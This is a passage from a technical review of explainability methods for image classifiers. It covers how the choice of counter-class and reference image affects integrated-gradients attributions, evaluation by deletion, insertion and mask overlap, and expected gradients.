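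Swapping grid cells instead of pixels hides the seam between the two images, but the parts may still not fit together. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping areas of the image, so in a real photograph their contents must be consistent. After a swap they may not be, and there may be no photograph that would produce the mixed grid. The experiment shows how the later layers respond to that grid, but not whether the network would reclassify a real bird with the new beak. Goyal and colleagues' pasted pictures of birds and digits only illustrate the swap.

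Dimitriou and colleagues give an example of such an impossible bird. According to the method of Vandenhende and colleagues, adding a striped wing to a gray catbird was enough for the network to classify it as a mockingbird. But the altered bird would still have the catbird's gray breast and the ring around its eye, and no mockingbird in the dataset has both. The edit correctly shows where the network's decision boundary is, but it would mislead someone trying to learn what mockingbirds look like.

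Generative models can change one region without pasting. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses an attribution map to find the most important region and redraws only that. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues let the user mark the region, and their model repaints it under guidance from the classifier. The result can look much more natural than a hybrid, but because the new region is generated, the user has no source photograph in which to check that such a feature exists.

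## How the class of the reference changes the attribution

All of these methods need a counter-class, and there are usually many to choose from. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 candidates, and different ones can produce quite different attributions for the same input.

### Ways to choose the counter-class

Each way of choosing the counter-class answers a different question:

| Counter-class | Question that the attribution answers |
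|---|---|
| A class that the user names | Why a Doberman rather than a Rottweiler? |
| The model's runner-up | Why a Doberman rather than the model's second choice? |
| One of the model's top few alternatives | Why a Doberman rather than something else the model finds plausible? |
| A "normal" class | What is wrong with this wafer? |
| Any other class, drawn at random | What sets a Doberman apart from everything else in the dataset? |

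Xie, Li and colleagues list several rules from earlier work for choosing the reference class in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. One rule uses the class that a smaller model predicts for the same image, so the attribution explains why the two models disagree.

Naming a class suits users who have an alternative in mind. Others can use the model's own top predictions. Wang and Wang argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people want to know why a picture of apple pie isn't bread pudding, not why it isn't Greek salad. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) pick the counter-class at random from the model's top few alternatives. If the counter-class for a photograph of a goose is a coot, for example, their method looks for a small set of regions whose removal would change the prediction from goose to coot. They use the result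 to make new training images rather than to explain the prediction to a user.

Fault detection has a natural counter-class, the normal case. For wafer maps, Zhuo and Ge use wafers without a failure pattern as references. If the reference had a scratch instead, the attribution for a wafer with a failed centre could reflect the scratch as well as the centre. ImageNet has no normal class, so there they sample references at random by default. They recommend drawing one or two images from each of many classes.

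### When the runner-up is another object

The model's second choice can be a label for a different object in the image. Xie and colleagues show a photograph with a cello on the right and another stringed instrument on the left. ResNet-50 gives it a probability of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo and 0.021 for violin. The second choice, acoustic guitar, is a label for the other instrument. Contrasting the cello with a guitar would therefore mainly show where the cello is in the picture, while contrasting it with a violin would show what makes it a cello.

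To tell these cases apart, Xie and colleagues ran the classifier on its training images and grouped the classes that often appeared together among its top predictions. The groups therefore reflect which classes the network confuses rather than which words have similar meanings. Screwdrivers and syringes are far apart in WordNet, the database of word meanings behind ImageNet's classes, but GoogLeNet scored one photograph of a screwdriver 0.49 for screwdriver and 0.38 for syringe. Some groups contain objects that merely occur together, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard.

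One contrastive method subtracts the attribution map for the rival classes in the same group from the map for the target class, without using a reference image. In a user study, 120 students tried to match two maps with two labels, and each student saw maps from only one method. Students who saw an ordinary map for each class did no better than guessing. Those who had trained image networks got 45 per cent right, and those who had not got 40 per cent. With the contrastive maps, the figures were 83 and 75 per cent.

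### Shared content cancels

A made-up example shows why the reference's class matters. Suppose a network recognises saxophones by a brass tube, a curved shape and a player. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the saxophone logit is 2 × tube + 3 × shape + 1 × player. The input shows a saxophone and its player, so its logit is 6.

| Reference | Tube | Shape | Player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
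| Trombone with a player | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Teapot | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Another saxophone with a player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These attributions come from integrated gradients along a straight line between the input's features and the reference's. IG2 moves the input toward the reference's representation. If the three features are also the representation, IG2 gives the same numbers, because it changes only the features on which the input and reference differ.

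When the reference for a saxophone image is a trombone, the attribution map leaves out the player, which most viewers would call a distraction. It also leaves out the tube, which is evidence for a saxophone but equally good evidence for a trombone. A teapot reference keeps both in the map. A reference from a related class therefore gives a cleaner map that covers less of the object than a reference from an unrelated class does.

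The credit for the player is correct, however, because this network does use the player to recognise saxophones. Someone checking the network for such shortcuts would want to know this, but the map would not show it if the trombone were the reference.

Wang and Wang get the same cancellation by changing the score instead of the reference. They start from a linear classifier, where adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class raises all the logits equally. No prediction changes, but the feature's attribution for any single logit goes up. Subtracting another class's attribution removes this increase.

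They compare three ways of subtracting. Suppose a network distinguishes 200 bird species, and a certain beak adds 4 each to the logits of the input's species and the runner-up but nothing to the other 198.

- Subtracting the runner-up's attribution leaves 4 − 4 = 0.
- Subtracting the average over the other 199 species leaves 4 − 4/199 = 3.98.
- Weighting the other species by their probabilities leaves 0.8, if the runner-up has 80 per cent of the probability that the input's species does not.

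The third version is the one they recommend. For gradients, it is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit. With $y$ for the logits, $p$ for the probabilities and $t$ for the input's class,

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

On bird photographs, subtracting the average gave almost the same maps as subtracting nothing. Subtracting the runner-up gave maps for the top two species that were exact opposites. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and found the same two patterns.

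The same arithmetic applies to reference images drawn uniformly from all other classes. One in 199 would come from the species that shares the beak, so the beak's average attribution would again be 3.98. In ImageNet, about 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so roughly one in eight random references for a Doberman would show a dog, and features common to all dogs would keep most of their attribution. Uniform sampling therefore comes closer to explaining why the model predicted Doberman at all than why it predicted that breed over other breeds.

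Wang and Wang also tested which maps highlight the features that distinguish two classes. They took bird photographs for which the network split its probability mainly between two species, blurred the pixels that counted against the runner-up, and measured the runner-up's share of the two species' combined probability. The share rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary GradCAM maps and to 0.776 with the probability-weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues got 0.461 and 0.759, starting from 0.288. Wang and Wang concluded that the ordinary maps were better at locating the whole object. Their methods use no reference image, which suggests that the trade-off comes from contrasting similar classes rather than from anything specific to IG2.

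### A digit and a question

Zhuo and Ge explained a handwritten 5 by comparing it with 3s, 6s and 9s. A stroke that closes the lower loop of a 5 turns it into a 6, and one that closes the upper loop turns it into a 9, so the pixels that matter depend on which digit the 5 is compared with. IG2 highlighted different areas for each counter-class. Expected gradients, with the same images as baselines, mostly highlighted the upper right corner of the 5. With a black baseline, the gaps in the 5 got no attribution because they are black too.

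They then edited the 5 to see which areas affected the prediction. Removing the upper right corner did not change it. Filling in the areas that IG2 had highlighted changed the network's prediction to the class of the reference in each case, and also removing the corner then made little difference. This is good evidence that IG2 found areas that matter for each contrast, but it comes from a single digit.

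Their text example, "What was the name of the Protestant revolt against the supremacy of the Pope?", shows cancellation word by word. A network classified the question as asking for an entity rather than, for example, a person, a place or a description. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave the most credit to "what" and "against". IG2 gave "what" much less credit with each of eight reference questions from other classes. "What" can begin almost any kind of question, so it hardly distinguishes the classes.

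With most of the references, IG2 highlighted "revolt", because replacing that word is the quickest way to change the class. Replacing it with "country", for example, would make the question about a location. The word "name" got more credit than with the all-zero baseline, except when the reference was a question about a person or a place. People and places also have names, so the word doesn't separate those classes from entities. With references from the question's own class, "revolt" counted against the prediction, which Zhuo and Ge call confusing.

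### Photographs with and without distractions

On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge compared references from related classes (the model's top three or four predictions) with references drawn at random from other classes. They divided the test images into those with an interfering object, such as the player beside a saxophone or a dog beside a basketball, and those with a plain background.

| Images | References | Mask AUC | Mask sum | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
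|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering object | Related classes | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.901 | 0.084 |
| Interfering object | Other classes | 0.864 | 0.273 | 0.876 | 0.086 |
| Plain background | Related classes | 0.755 | 0.633 | 0.537 | 0.119 |
| Plain background | Other classes | 0.781 | 0.613 | 0.568 | 0.126 |
| All | Related classes | 0.798 | 0.551 | 0.641 | 0.109 |
| All | Other classes | 0.805 | 0.516 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

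Related classes improved all four scores on images with an interfering object, though deletion barely changed. On plain backgrounds, related classes did worse on mask AUC and insertion but slightly better on mask sum and deletion. The whole set showed the same split, with the two kinds of reference nearly tied on mask AUC. Zhuo and Ge give no error margins, so a difference as small as 0.798 against 0.805 could be due to chance.

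The difference between the two mask scores is consistent with the trade-off. A map that marks only a Doberman's head can have a high mask sum, because nearly all its attribution falls inside the dog's outline. Mask AUC also compares the unmarked parts of the dog with the background, so gaps in coverage lower that score.

Which rule scores better overall depends on the proportion of images with plain backgrounds, which was about 72 per cent in this test set. Based on the mask AUC in each group, related classes would score higher overall if more than about 39 per cent of the images had interfering objects. Zhuo and Ge suggest using related classes for images with interfering objects and other classes for the rest. That would give a mask AUC of about 0.816 on this test set, only slightly better than the 0.805 for random classes throughout. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which objects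 are distractions, and so assume part of what the attribution should reveal.

Related classes may help with interfering objects partly because a runner-up class can be the class of the interfering object. If a dog stands beside a basketball, the network's top predictions may include the dog's breed. A reference image of that breed also shows such a dog, so the dog cancels out of the attribution and the basketball remains. The test doesn't separate these cases from those in which the related class is another plausible label for the main object.

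A generated counterfactual can remove distractions even when its class is unlike the input's. Eckstein and colleagues translate each input into every other class and expect the translation to keep the input's orientation, lighting and background. These would then cancel out for any choice of class, and the class would determine only which evidence about the object remained. But it's hard to translate a saxophone into a teapot without changing anything else, so this works best for classes that are already alike.

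### Faces

CelebA is a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling or wearing earrings. Zhuo and Ge explained one label at a time and counted the labels on which the reference and the input differed. Across 300 faces, the attributions got worse as more labels differed. They were worst when the reference and the input had the same value for the label being explained. If both people wear earrings, the earrings cancel out, as everything did when the input and the reference were both saxophones.

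More similar references were better for faces, but for ImageNet this was clearly true only of images with interfering objects. The outlines probably explain the difference. In CelebA, the outline covers only the part of the face that goes with the label, such as the hair or the earrings. Most of what two similar faces share lies outside the outline, so cancelling that shared content improves the score. In ImageNet, the outline covers the whole object, including the parts that a Doberman shares with other dogs, so the score falls when those parts cancel.

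An attribution map may be called "incomplete" partly because it is compared with the object's whole outline. Someone who asks why a dog is a Doberman rather than a Rottweiler should get a map of the parts that distinguish the two breeds, but mask AUC penalises that map for leaving out the rest of the dog.

### Does the class matter more than the image?

Zhuo and Ge claim that IG2 depends more on the reference's class than on the particular image. They support this with example maps but give no numbers comparing the two effects. In their ImageNet test, changing the type of class altered mask AUC by at most 0.041, while replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance lowered it by 0.055. However, each map in that test is an average over several references, which reduces the effect of any one class.

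Results from Geiger and colleagues are evidence against the claim for ordinary integrated gradients on medical images. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures mask overlap (higher is better).

| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random images, all classes | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 50 random healthy images | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
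| One random healthy image | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| One generated healthy version of the input | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Leaving diseased images out of the sample made almost no difference (first two rows). Replacing a random healthy image with a healthy image that matched the patient made a much larger difference (last two rows), even though the class stayed the same. The first comparison understates the effect of class because the sample from all classes already includes healthy images.

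Ordinary integrated gradients follows a straight line between the pixels of the two images, so content cancels only if it is in the same place in both. Tumours are usually in different places in different patients, so using a reference image that also shows a tumour does little harm. IG2 compares representations instead, and an earring may activate the same features wherever it appears. This may be why references with the same label did so badly on CelebA, and class could matter more for IG2 than for ordinary integrated gradients.

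Even for IG2, the claim probably depends on which classes are compared. Suppose the representations of two Rottweiler photographs are typically 10 apart. If the average Rottweiler is 30 from the average teapot, switching between those classes changes the target more than switching photographs does. If the average Rottweiler is only 5 from the average of another black-and-tan breed, switching photographs changes the target more. Users who want a fine-grained contrast should therefore worry most about the particular image.

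### Stand-ins for distance

The ImageNet and CelebA tests used class rank and label distance as rough substitutes for how close the references were to the input in the network's representation, which neither test measured.

Class rank depends only on the input, so every photograph of the runner-up class has the same rank, whether it shows a dog in the same pose as the input or a close-up of a puppy's nose. Label distance varies between references, but it weights every label equally, so a hat counts as much as an oval face. Label distance is probably the better substitute, because the CelebA network learned to predict those 40 labels and its representation should reflect them.

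Related classes may therefore have reduced noise on ImageNet either because they make the comparison more specific or because their images tend to be closer to the input. A researcher could test these explanations separately by using a nearest-image search to find references from related and unrelated classes at the same distance from the input, then comparing the maps. This may be impossible for very different classes, since there may be no photograph of a teapot that is as close to a photograph of a saxophone as most photographs of trombones are.

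## How the choice of reference image changes the attribution, and how this is measured

A nearest-image search compares representations, but the error bound that Geiger and colleagues proved for integrated gradients depends on pixel distances. Their tests on medical images also show how much the results vary with the baseline.

### A limit on the error

Let $x^*$ be the ideal counterfactual, which differs from the input only at the diseased pixels. With any other baseline $x'$, the attribution map differs from the one for $x^*$ by at most

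$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;x') - \mathrm{IG}(x;x^*)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert_2 + G\Big)\,\lVert x'-x^*\rVert_2$$

$L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the image changes, and $G$ is the largest gradient for any single pixel along the path.

The two terms in brackets correspond to two effects of moving the baseline. First, the pixel differences in the attribution formula change, and each multiplies a gradient no larger than $G$. Second, the path passes through different images, where the gradients may be different. Both paths end at the input, so the gap between them shrinks from the distance between the baselines to zero. The average gap is half that distance, which gives the factor $L/2$.

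The proof assumes that $L$ and $G$ are finite. Many image networks have sharp bends that make their gradients jump, so no finite $L$ exists for them. The assumption is more plausible for the classifier in these experiments, a transformer with mostly smooth components. Even then, $L$ and $G$ are hard to calculate for a large network, so the bound is mainly useful for comparing baselines. For given values of $L$ and $G$, halving the distance halves the largest possible error.

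That comparison does not hold for distances between representations. Two images that show a Rottweiler in different parts of the frame can be equally close to an image of a Doberman in representation but at very different pixel distances from the ideal counterfactual.

A small pixel distance from the ideal counterfactual does not guarantee a good baseline either. Suppose a 512 × 512 scan shows a tumour of 5,000 pixels, each 0.3 brighter than healthy tissue on a scale from 0 to 1. The scan is then 0.3 × √5,000 ≈ 21 away from its ideal counterfactual. A healthy scan from another patient that typically differs from that counterfactual by 0.1 at each pixel is 0.1 × 512 ≈ 51 away. The diseased scan is the better baseline by distance alone, but using it would produce a blank attribution map. The bound therefore helps only in choosing among baselines that show no signs of disease.

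### Spoiling a good baseline

To check the result, Geiger and colleagues built a case in which they knew the ideal counterfactual. They pasted tumour-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans, so each original scan was the exact healthy version of its altered copy, and trained a classifier to detect the objects. The attribution maps gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from the original scan to generated approximations and then to a black image. With real patients, adding noise to the generated baselines also made the maps worse.

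Both experiments start with a good baseline and make it worse step by step, so they don't show whether distance can rank unrelated images, such as the scans of two other patients.

### Baselines for medical images

The main comparison used 80 pressure recordings of the oesophagus, 263 chest X-rays showing collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans showing tumours. Each image came with an outline of the diseased region. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower values are better. The standard errors are at most 0.02.

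| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White image | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 random healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated counterfactual, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
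| Generated counterfactual, variational autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The ranking of the simple baselines depends on what the disease looks like. The tumours in these brain scans are mostly bright, so a black image differs most from the scan at the tumour. A collapsed lung can appear dark, and for that condition the black image did worse than a white or blurred one.

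Pixel distance explains only some of these results. Suppose a pixel's brightness has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across healthy images. The expected squared difference between that pixel in a new healthy image and in the reference is $v$ if the reference is the mean image, $2v$ if it is a random healthy image and $v + m^2$ if it is black. If patients' ideal counterfactuals resemble other healthy images, the mean image is the closest of the three to them on average. Of the three, it had the lowest share outside the outline on pressure recordings and chest X-rays, but the highest on brain scans, at 0.83 against 0.75 for a random scan and 0.65 for black. Realism doesn't explain the order on brain scans either, because a black image is as unrealistic as the blurred average of many brains. The brightness of the tumours probably matters more than pixel distance or realism.

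These baselines did not include the healthy image nearest to the patient's own, so it is unknown how much of the generated images' advantage over random ones that image would also have.

### How the generated baselines work

The two generated baselines are made differently. With the variational autoencoder, the program adjusts the compressed version of the scan until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the decoded image is healthy, or until it reaches 50 steps. It then uses the decoded image as the baseline.

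The diffusion model adds some noise to the scan and then removes it step by step, while steering the image toward the class "healthy". The coarse structure of the scan survives the noise, so the result still resembles the patient's original scan. The program then pulls regions that changed only slightly back toward the original. This procedure doesn't use the classifier, so the good results for diffusion baselines can't come from fitting the baseline to the classifier.

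When the difference between the scan and the generated image was used as the map, 87 to 97 per cent of it lay outside the outline, although with a perfect generated image the difference would show the disease. The generators changed the diseased region 1.7 to 5.4 times as much per pixel as the rest of the image, but the rest is much larger. If the outline covers 5 per cent of the image and its pixels change four times as much, 83 per cent of the total change still lies outside it. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by weighting each change by the classifier's sensitivity to it. The plain difference did better in the tests by Eckstein and colleagues, presumably because their translated images contained less irrelevant change.

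Sobieski and Biecek (2024) show the same effect on a face in *Global Counterfactual Directions*. Their generative model edited an image of a smiling woman so that the classifier no longer detected a smile, but it also slightly altered her hair clip and eyes. With the edited image as the baseline, the attribution fell mostly on the teeth and the tip of the nose, and the irrelevant changes received almost none. Their method has no access to the classifier's gradients, so it estimates them from the changes in score between successive images on the path. The same kind of estimate with a black baseline gave a map they call meaningless. This is only one example, though, and the two maps also used different paths.

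The image at the other end of the path also affects the attribution. In one test, Geiger and colleagues kept the autoencoder's baseline but replaced the patient's scan with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of it. On brain scans, the share of attribution outside the outline rose from 0.61 to 0.84. The map got worse even though the two ends of the path were probably more alike, since both now came from the same decoder.

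### Nearness in the classifier's features

One of the realism tests almost measures nearness in representation. Geiger and colleagues compared groups of images by the average and spread of their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. A lower score means the group is more like real healthy images.

| Group | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other healthy images | 52 | 21 | 16 |
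| Diffusion counterfactuals | 599 | 348 | 814 |
| Autoencoder counterfactuals | 443 | 388 | 291 |
| Images showing disease | 1,038 | 414 | 1,240 |

Both kinds of generated image are closer to healthy images than the diseased ones are, but on chest X-rays the improvement is small. On brain scans, the autoencoder's images are much closer than the diffusion model's, but the two methods' attribution maps are about equally good (0.61 and 0.60). The measure may be biased toward the autoencoder, because its procedure keeps adjusting the image until the same classifier labels it healthy.

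For each generated baseline, the researchers also averaged the cosine distance between its representation and those of the five nearest healthy images. Baselines with a smaller distance tended to give maps with less attribution outside the outline. This held for both generators on all three image sets, except for the diffusion model on chest X-rays.

This is some evidence that nearness in representation is useful. However, it measures how close the baseline is to healthy images in general, whereas a nearest-image search looks for a baseline close to the input.

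### The poor results for IG2

On brain scans, IG2 put 91 per cent of the attribution outside the outline, more than any other baseline in the table, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.07, against 0.39 for a black baseline. IG2 also did worst on chest X-rays. These results conflict with those of Zhuo and Ge, who found that IG2 did well on wafer maps, where a failure also stands out against a normal background.

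One reason to give this test less weight is that some methods may have been run with unsuitable settings. Geiger and colleagues also included Guided IG, which normally takes a very different path from ordinary integrated gradients. Its average scores on all three measures and all three sets of images are identical, at the precision given, to those of ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline, so its path probably stayed close to the straight line. If unsuitable settings caused this, they may also have affected IG2, which is sensitive to its step size.

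### Six baselines for gene splicing

In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared ways of choosing a baseline on a genetics problem. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it can keep or leave out certain segments, called exons. Their network used 1,357 features to predict which exons a tissue would keep, and they combined these features into 781 groups of closely related ones. They wanted to know what distinguishes exons that every tissue keeps from those that brain tissue treats differently.

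An all-zero baseline makes little sense here, because one of the features is the exon's length and no exon has a length of zero. They compared it with five alternatives:

- Encoded zero: the output of an autoencoder's decoder when its input is all zeros, which roughly represents the average of the data.
- Median: the exons of the reference class closest to that class's median.
- k-means: the centres of clusters within the reference class.
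- Close: exons of the reference class near the input, but leaving out the very closest in case it is an extreme outlier.
- Random: exons drawn at random from the reference class.

The "close" baseline is one of the nearest unlike neighbours, though not the very nearest. Distance is Euclidean and is measured on the original features rather than the network's representations.

The researchers then tested which groups of features had significantly larger attributions for the brain exons than for a random set of exons. With a straight path, they found none using the zero baseline, 73 using encoded zero and 621 using the median, the most of any baseline.

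These counts exaggerate the differences in quality. When Jha and colleagues trained networks on only the significant groups, accuracy stopped improving after about 70 to 100 groups, and all versions that had found more than that predicted about equally well. The 621 groups are also 80 per cent of the total, so the test hardly narrowed down the list. Such a high share may be partly correct, because the researchers had compiled the features from published work on what controls splicing.

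The zero baseline failed partly because the path from it was a straight line. When the path ran through neighbouring training examples instead, the zero baseline yielded 488 significant groups. The choice of path made little difference with the median baseline.

A further check compared the highest-ranked features with ones already associated with splicing in the brain. Maps with the median baseline picked out more of these than Deep SHAP did, while those with encoded zero did about as well as Deep SHAP. Jha and colleagues recommend the median for this kind of data, so typical members of the reference class did better than close ones here. However, counting significant features may have favored the median, because close baselines change from exon to exon and the extra variation makes it harder for any feature to reach significance.

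They also tested a prediction of the method on biological data. For exons that are processed differently in the liver, the significant features included a pattern that the protein A1CF binds to. In mice without the A1CF gene, the exons that changed overlapped significantly with the liver-specific ones. This is good evidence that the attributions reflect something real, and it doesn't rely on an outline or a deletion score. But the analysis used both encoded-zero and median baselines, so it doesn't show which was better.

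### The size of the effect on photographs

Kim and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters for ordinary photographs, using 500 ImageNet images, the network ResNet-18 and three baselines: a black image, an image filled with the average colour and a blurred copy of the input. Each score is again the insertion score minus the deletion score. Spectral IG, their own method, uses a path that adds broad structure before fine detail.

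| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients, to 0.304. With the black baseline, it came eighth of ten methods in the main comparison on this network. The higher score would have put it third, well ahead of IG2. Much of the apparent difference between methods can therefore come from their baselines.

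Each method did best with a different baseline, so the table doesn't identify a best baseline overall. It also includes no images of another class as baselines. Judging by its scores, a new kind of reference image would have to improve the score by considerably more than a few hundredths to show that it beats a simple blur.

### The fill can decide the winner

Deletion scores are a poor way to rank references, because the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In the linear example from the beginning, the score is $F = 2x_1 + x_2$, and the input (3, 4) scores 10. With the reference (0, 0), the attributions are 6 and 4, so the deletion test removes feature 1 first. With (3, 1), the attributions are 0 and 3, so it removes feature 2 first. The table shows how the score falls.

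| Fill | Order from reference (0, 0) | Order from reference (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10, 4, 0 | 10, 6, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 7, 7 |

For every linear model, each reference gives the best feature ranking when deleted features are filled with that reference's values. Replacing feature $i$ with the reference's value lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the attribution that integrated gradients gives the feature with that reference as the baseline. Replacing features in descending order of attribution therefore lowers the score at least as fast as any other order.

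Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, which attribution methods score best on a deletion test depends on how the test changes the deleted pixels. If it sets them to zero, the methods that rank pixels by weight times value score best, including integrated gradients with a black baseline. If it adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the best methods rank pixels by weight alone, as a plain gradient does. Both results also hold for insertion tests.

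Several tests of reference images have this problem to some degree. The tissue-slide test in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* used patches from another class both as its starting point and as baselines. In one of their deletion tests, Geiger and colleagues replaced pixels with the average of all healthy training images, which was also one of the baselines in their main comparison. They found that the results changed with the fill and decided not to rely on these tests.

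A fill from the counter-class can suit the question being asked. Someone who asks why a dog is a Doberman rather than a Rottweiler wants to know which parts would have to become like a Rottweiler's, and filling those parts from an image of a Rottweiler tests this. The same test would be unfair to a map made for a different question, such as why the dog is not a poodle. It would be fairer to compare two references of the same class, using other images of that class as the fill. Averaging the score over many such fills would keep a reference from scoring well only because it resembles one of them.

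### Insertion scores and unfamiliar images

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images to see how much the fill matters. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill. Their ranking by insertion score was more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue this stability is misleading.

They measured how unfamiliar each partly filled image was by the distance between its representation and that of the nearest training image. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill, so much of the test uses unfamiliar images. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from these images. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal again, whatever the fill. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images, because that test starts with the original photograph.

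Kim and colleagues subtract one score from the other to try to cancel such distortions. Picard and colleagues tried the same subtraction with 10 fills and 12 methods and found that the ranking still depended on the fill.

A more natural fill can still make an accurate map look wrong. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it. But a generative model used to fill the gap will probably add more snow, so the husky score stays high and the map appears to be wrong. A real reference photograph could cause the same problem if it also shows snow.

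Picard and colleagues propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the input. They start with an image built from the average frequency content of the dataset's images and adjust it until the activations in the layer before the class scores are close to zero. The objective resembles IG2's, with zeros in place of the reference's representation. This fill removed more information than the usual ones at the same degree of unfamiliarity. It looks different for every network, so a plain black square is a poor guide to what a network treats as empty.

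Retraining the network on the filled images also gets around the problem, because the network can learn that the fill carries no information. Kim and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, replacing the highest-scored pixels with average values. This requires a new training run for each method and each share of pixels removed. The result also describes a method's average performance over a dataset, so it doesn't show which of two photographs is the better reference for one input.

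### What the outlines measure

Measuring mask overlap doesn't require choosing a fill, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a map can match an outline perfectly and still misrepresent the model.

Generated baselines make this problem worse. If one matched the input exactly outside the outline, every pixel there would get zero attribution, and the map would get a perfect score for any classifier, even an untrained one with random weights. The score would then mainly measure how well the generator changed the diseased region. Real generated baselines are less precise, but they also concentrate their changes inside the outline.

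Suppose a classifier recognises collapsed lungs mainly by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A generator that repairs the lung but leaves the tube in place would produce a map with good mask overlap, even though the classifier depends on the tube. The classifier's score would barely fall between the input and the baseline, so reporting the score at both ends of the path would reveal the problem. Repeating the analysis with random weights, as Shih and colleagues did with their digits, would show whether the maps depend on the classifier at all.

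Geiger and colleagues examined the conflict between outlines and deletion tests. They took the map from the black baseline and erased everything outside the outline, which by their medical standard left no false attributions. This cleaned-up map did not do consistently well in the deletion tests. They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the outline, or that the filled images may be too unfamiliar for the test to be informative, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. They relied on the outlines because they wanted maps that make medical sense. However, if the classifier does use information outside the outline, scoring maps against the outlines penalises maps that show this accurately.

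The best test would use images in which the researchers know what the network relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe such a procedure for text, in which they add an artificial clue to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution finds it. The pasted tumours come close to this for images. Using the same data, a researcher could compare the exact healthy scan with a random healthy scan, the nearest one in pixels, and the nearest one in representation. This would measure how much a nearest-image search improves on a random choice and how far it falls short of using the exact healthy scan.

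### What to report

Different baselines answer different questions, so Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present one map as the only correct explanation.

They propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions, and offer it as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The items most relevant to reference images ask authors to state:

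- the model, and the exact output under explanation, such as a logit or a probability;
- the baseline, or the distribution from which they drew baselines and the number of samples;
- the path and the number of steps along it;
- the random seeds, and how much the results vary where sampling is involved;
- the result of a test with randomised weights or labels;
- at least one measure of how well the map reflects the model and one of how stable it is.

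If a reference was found by search, describing it only as "an image of another class" would not give readers enough detail to repeat the work. Authors would also need to name the counter-class and the pool of images, say whether they filtered the images by label or by prediction, and give the layer and distance measure used in the search. For IG2, they would also need to report the step size and the remaining distance between GradCF's representation and the reference's.

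The item on measures also has a gap. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports describes integrated gradients with a blurred baseline and gives an insertion score of 0.74, but it doesn't name the fill, so readers can't tell whether 0.74 is better or worse than another study's score.

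## Averaging attributions over many references

Any single reference photograph leaves traces of itself, such as its background or the dog's pose, in the attribution map. Averaging the maps from many references weakens these traces, because each photograph leaves different ones. Comparing the maps before averaging also shows how much they depend on the choice of photograph.

### Expected gradients

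Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from a set of real examples. The obvious procedure would be to run integrated gradients in full for every baseline. They instead merge the average over baselines with the average over points on the line:

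$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$D$ is the distribution of references, $U(0,1)$ gives every α between 0 and 1 the same chance, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over both. A program estimates this average by sampling:

1. Draw a reference at random.
2. Draw a random α, which picks a point on the line between the reference and the input.
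3. Compute the gradient at that point, and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the input and the reference.
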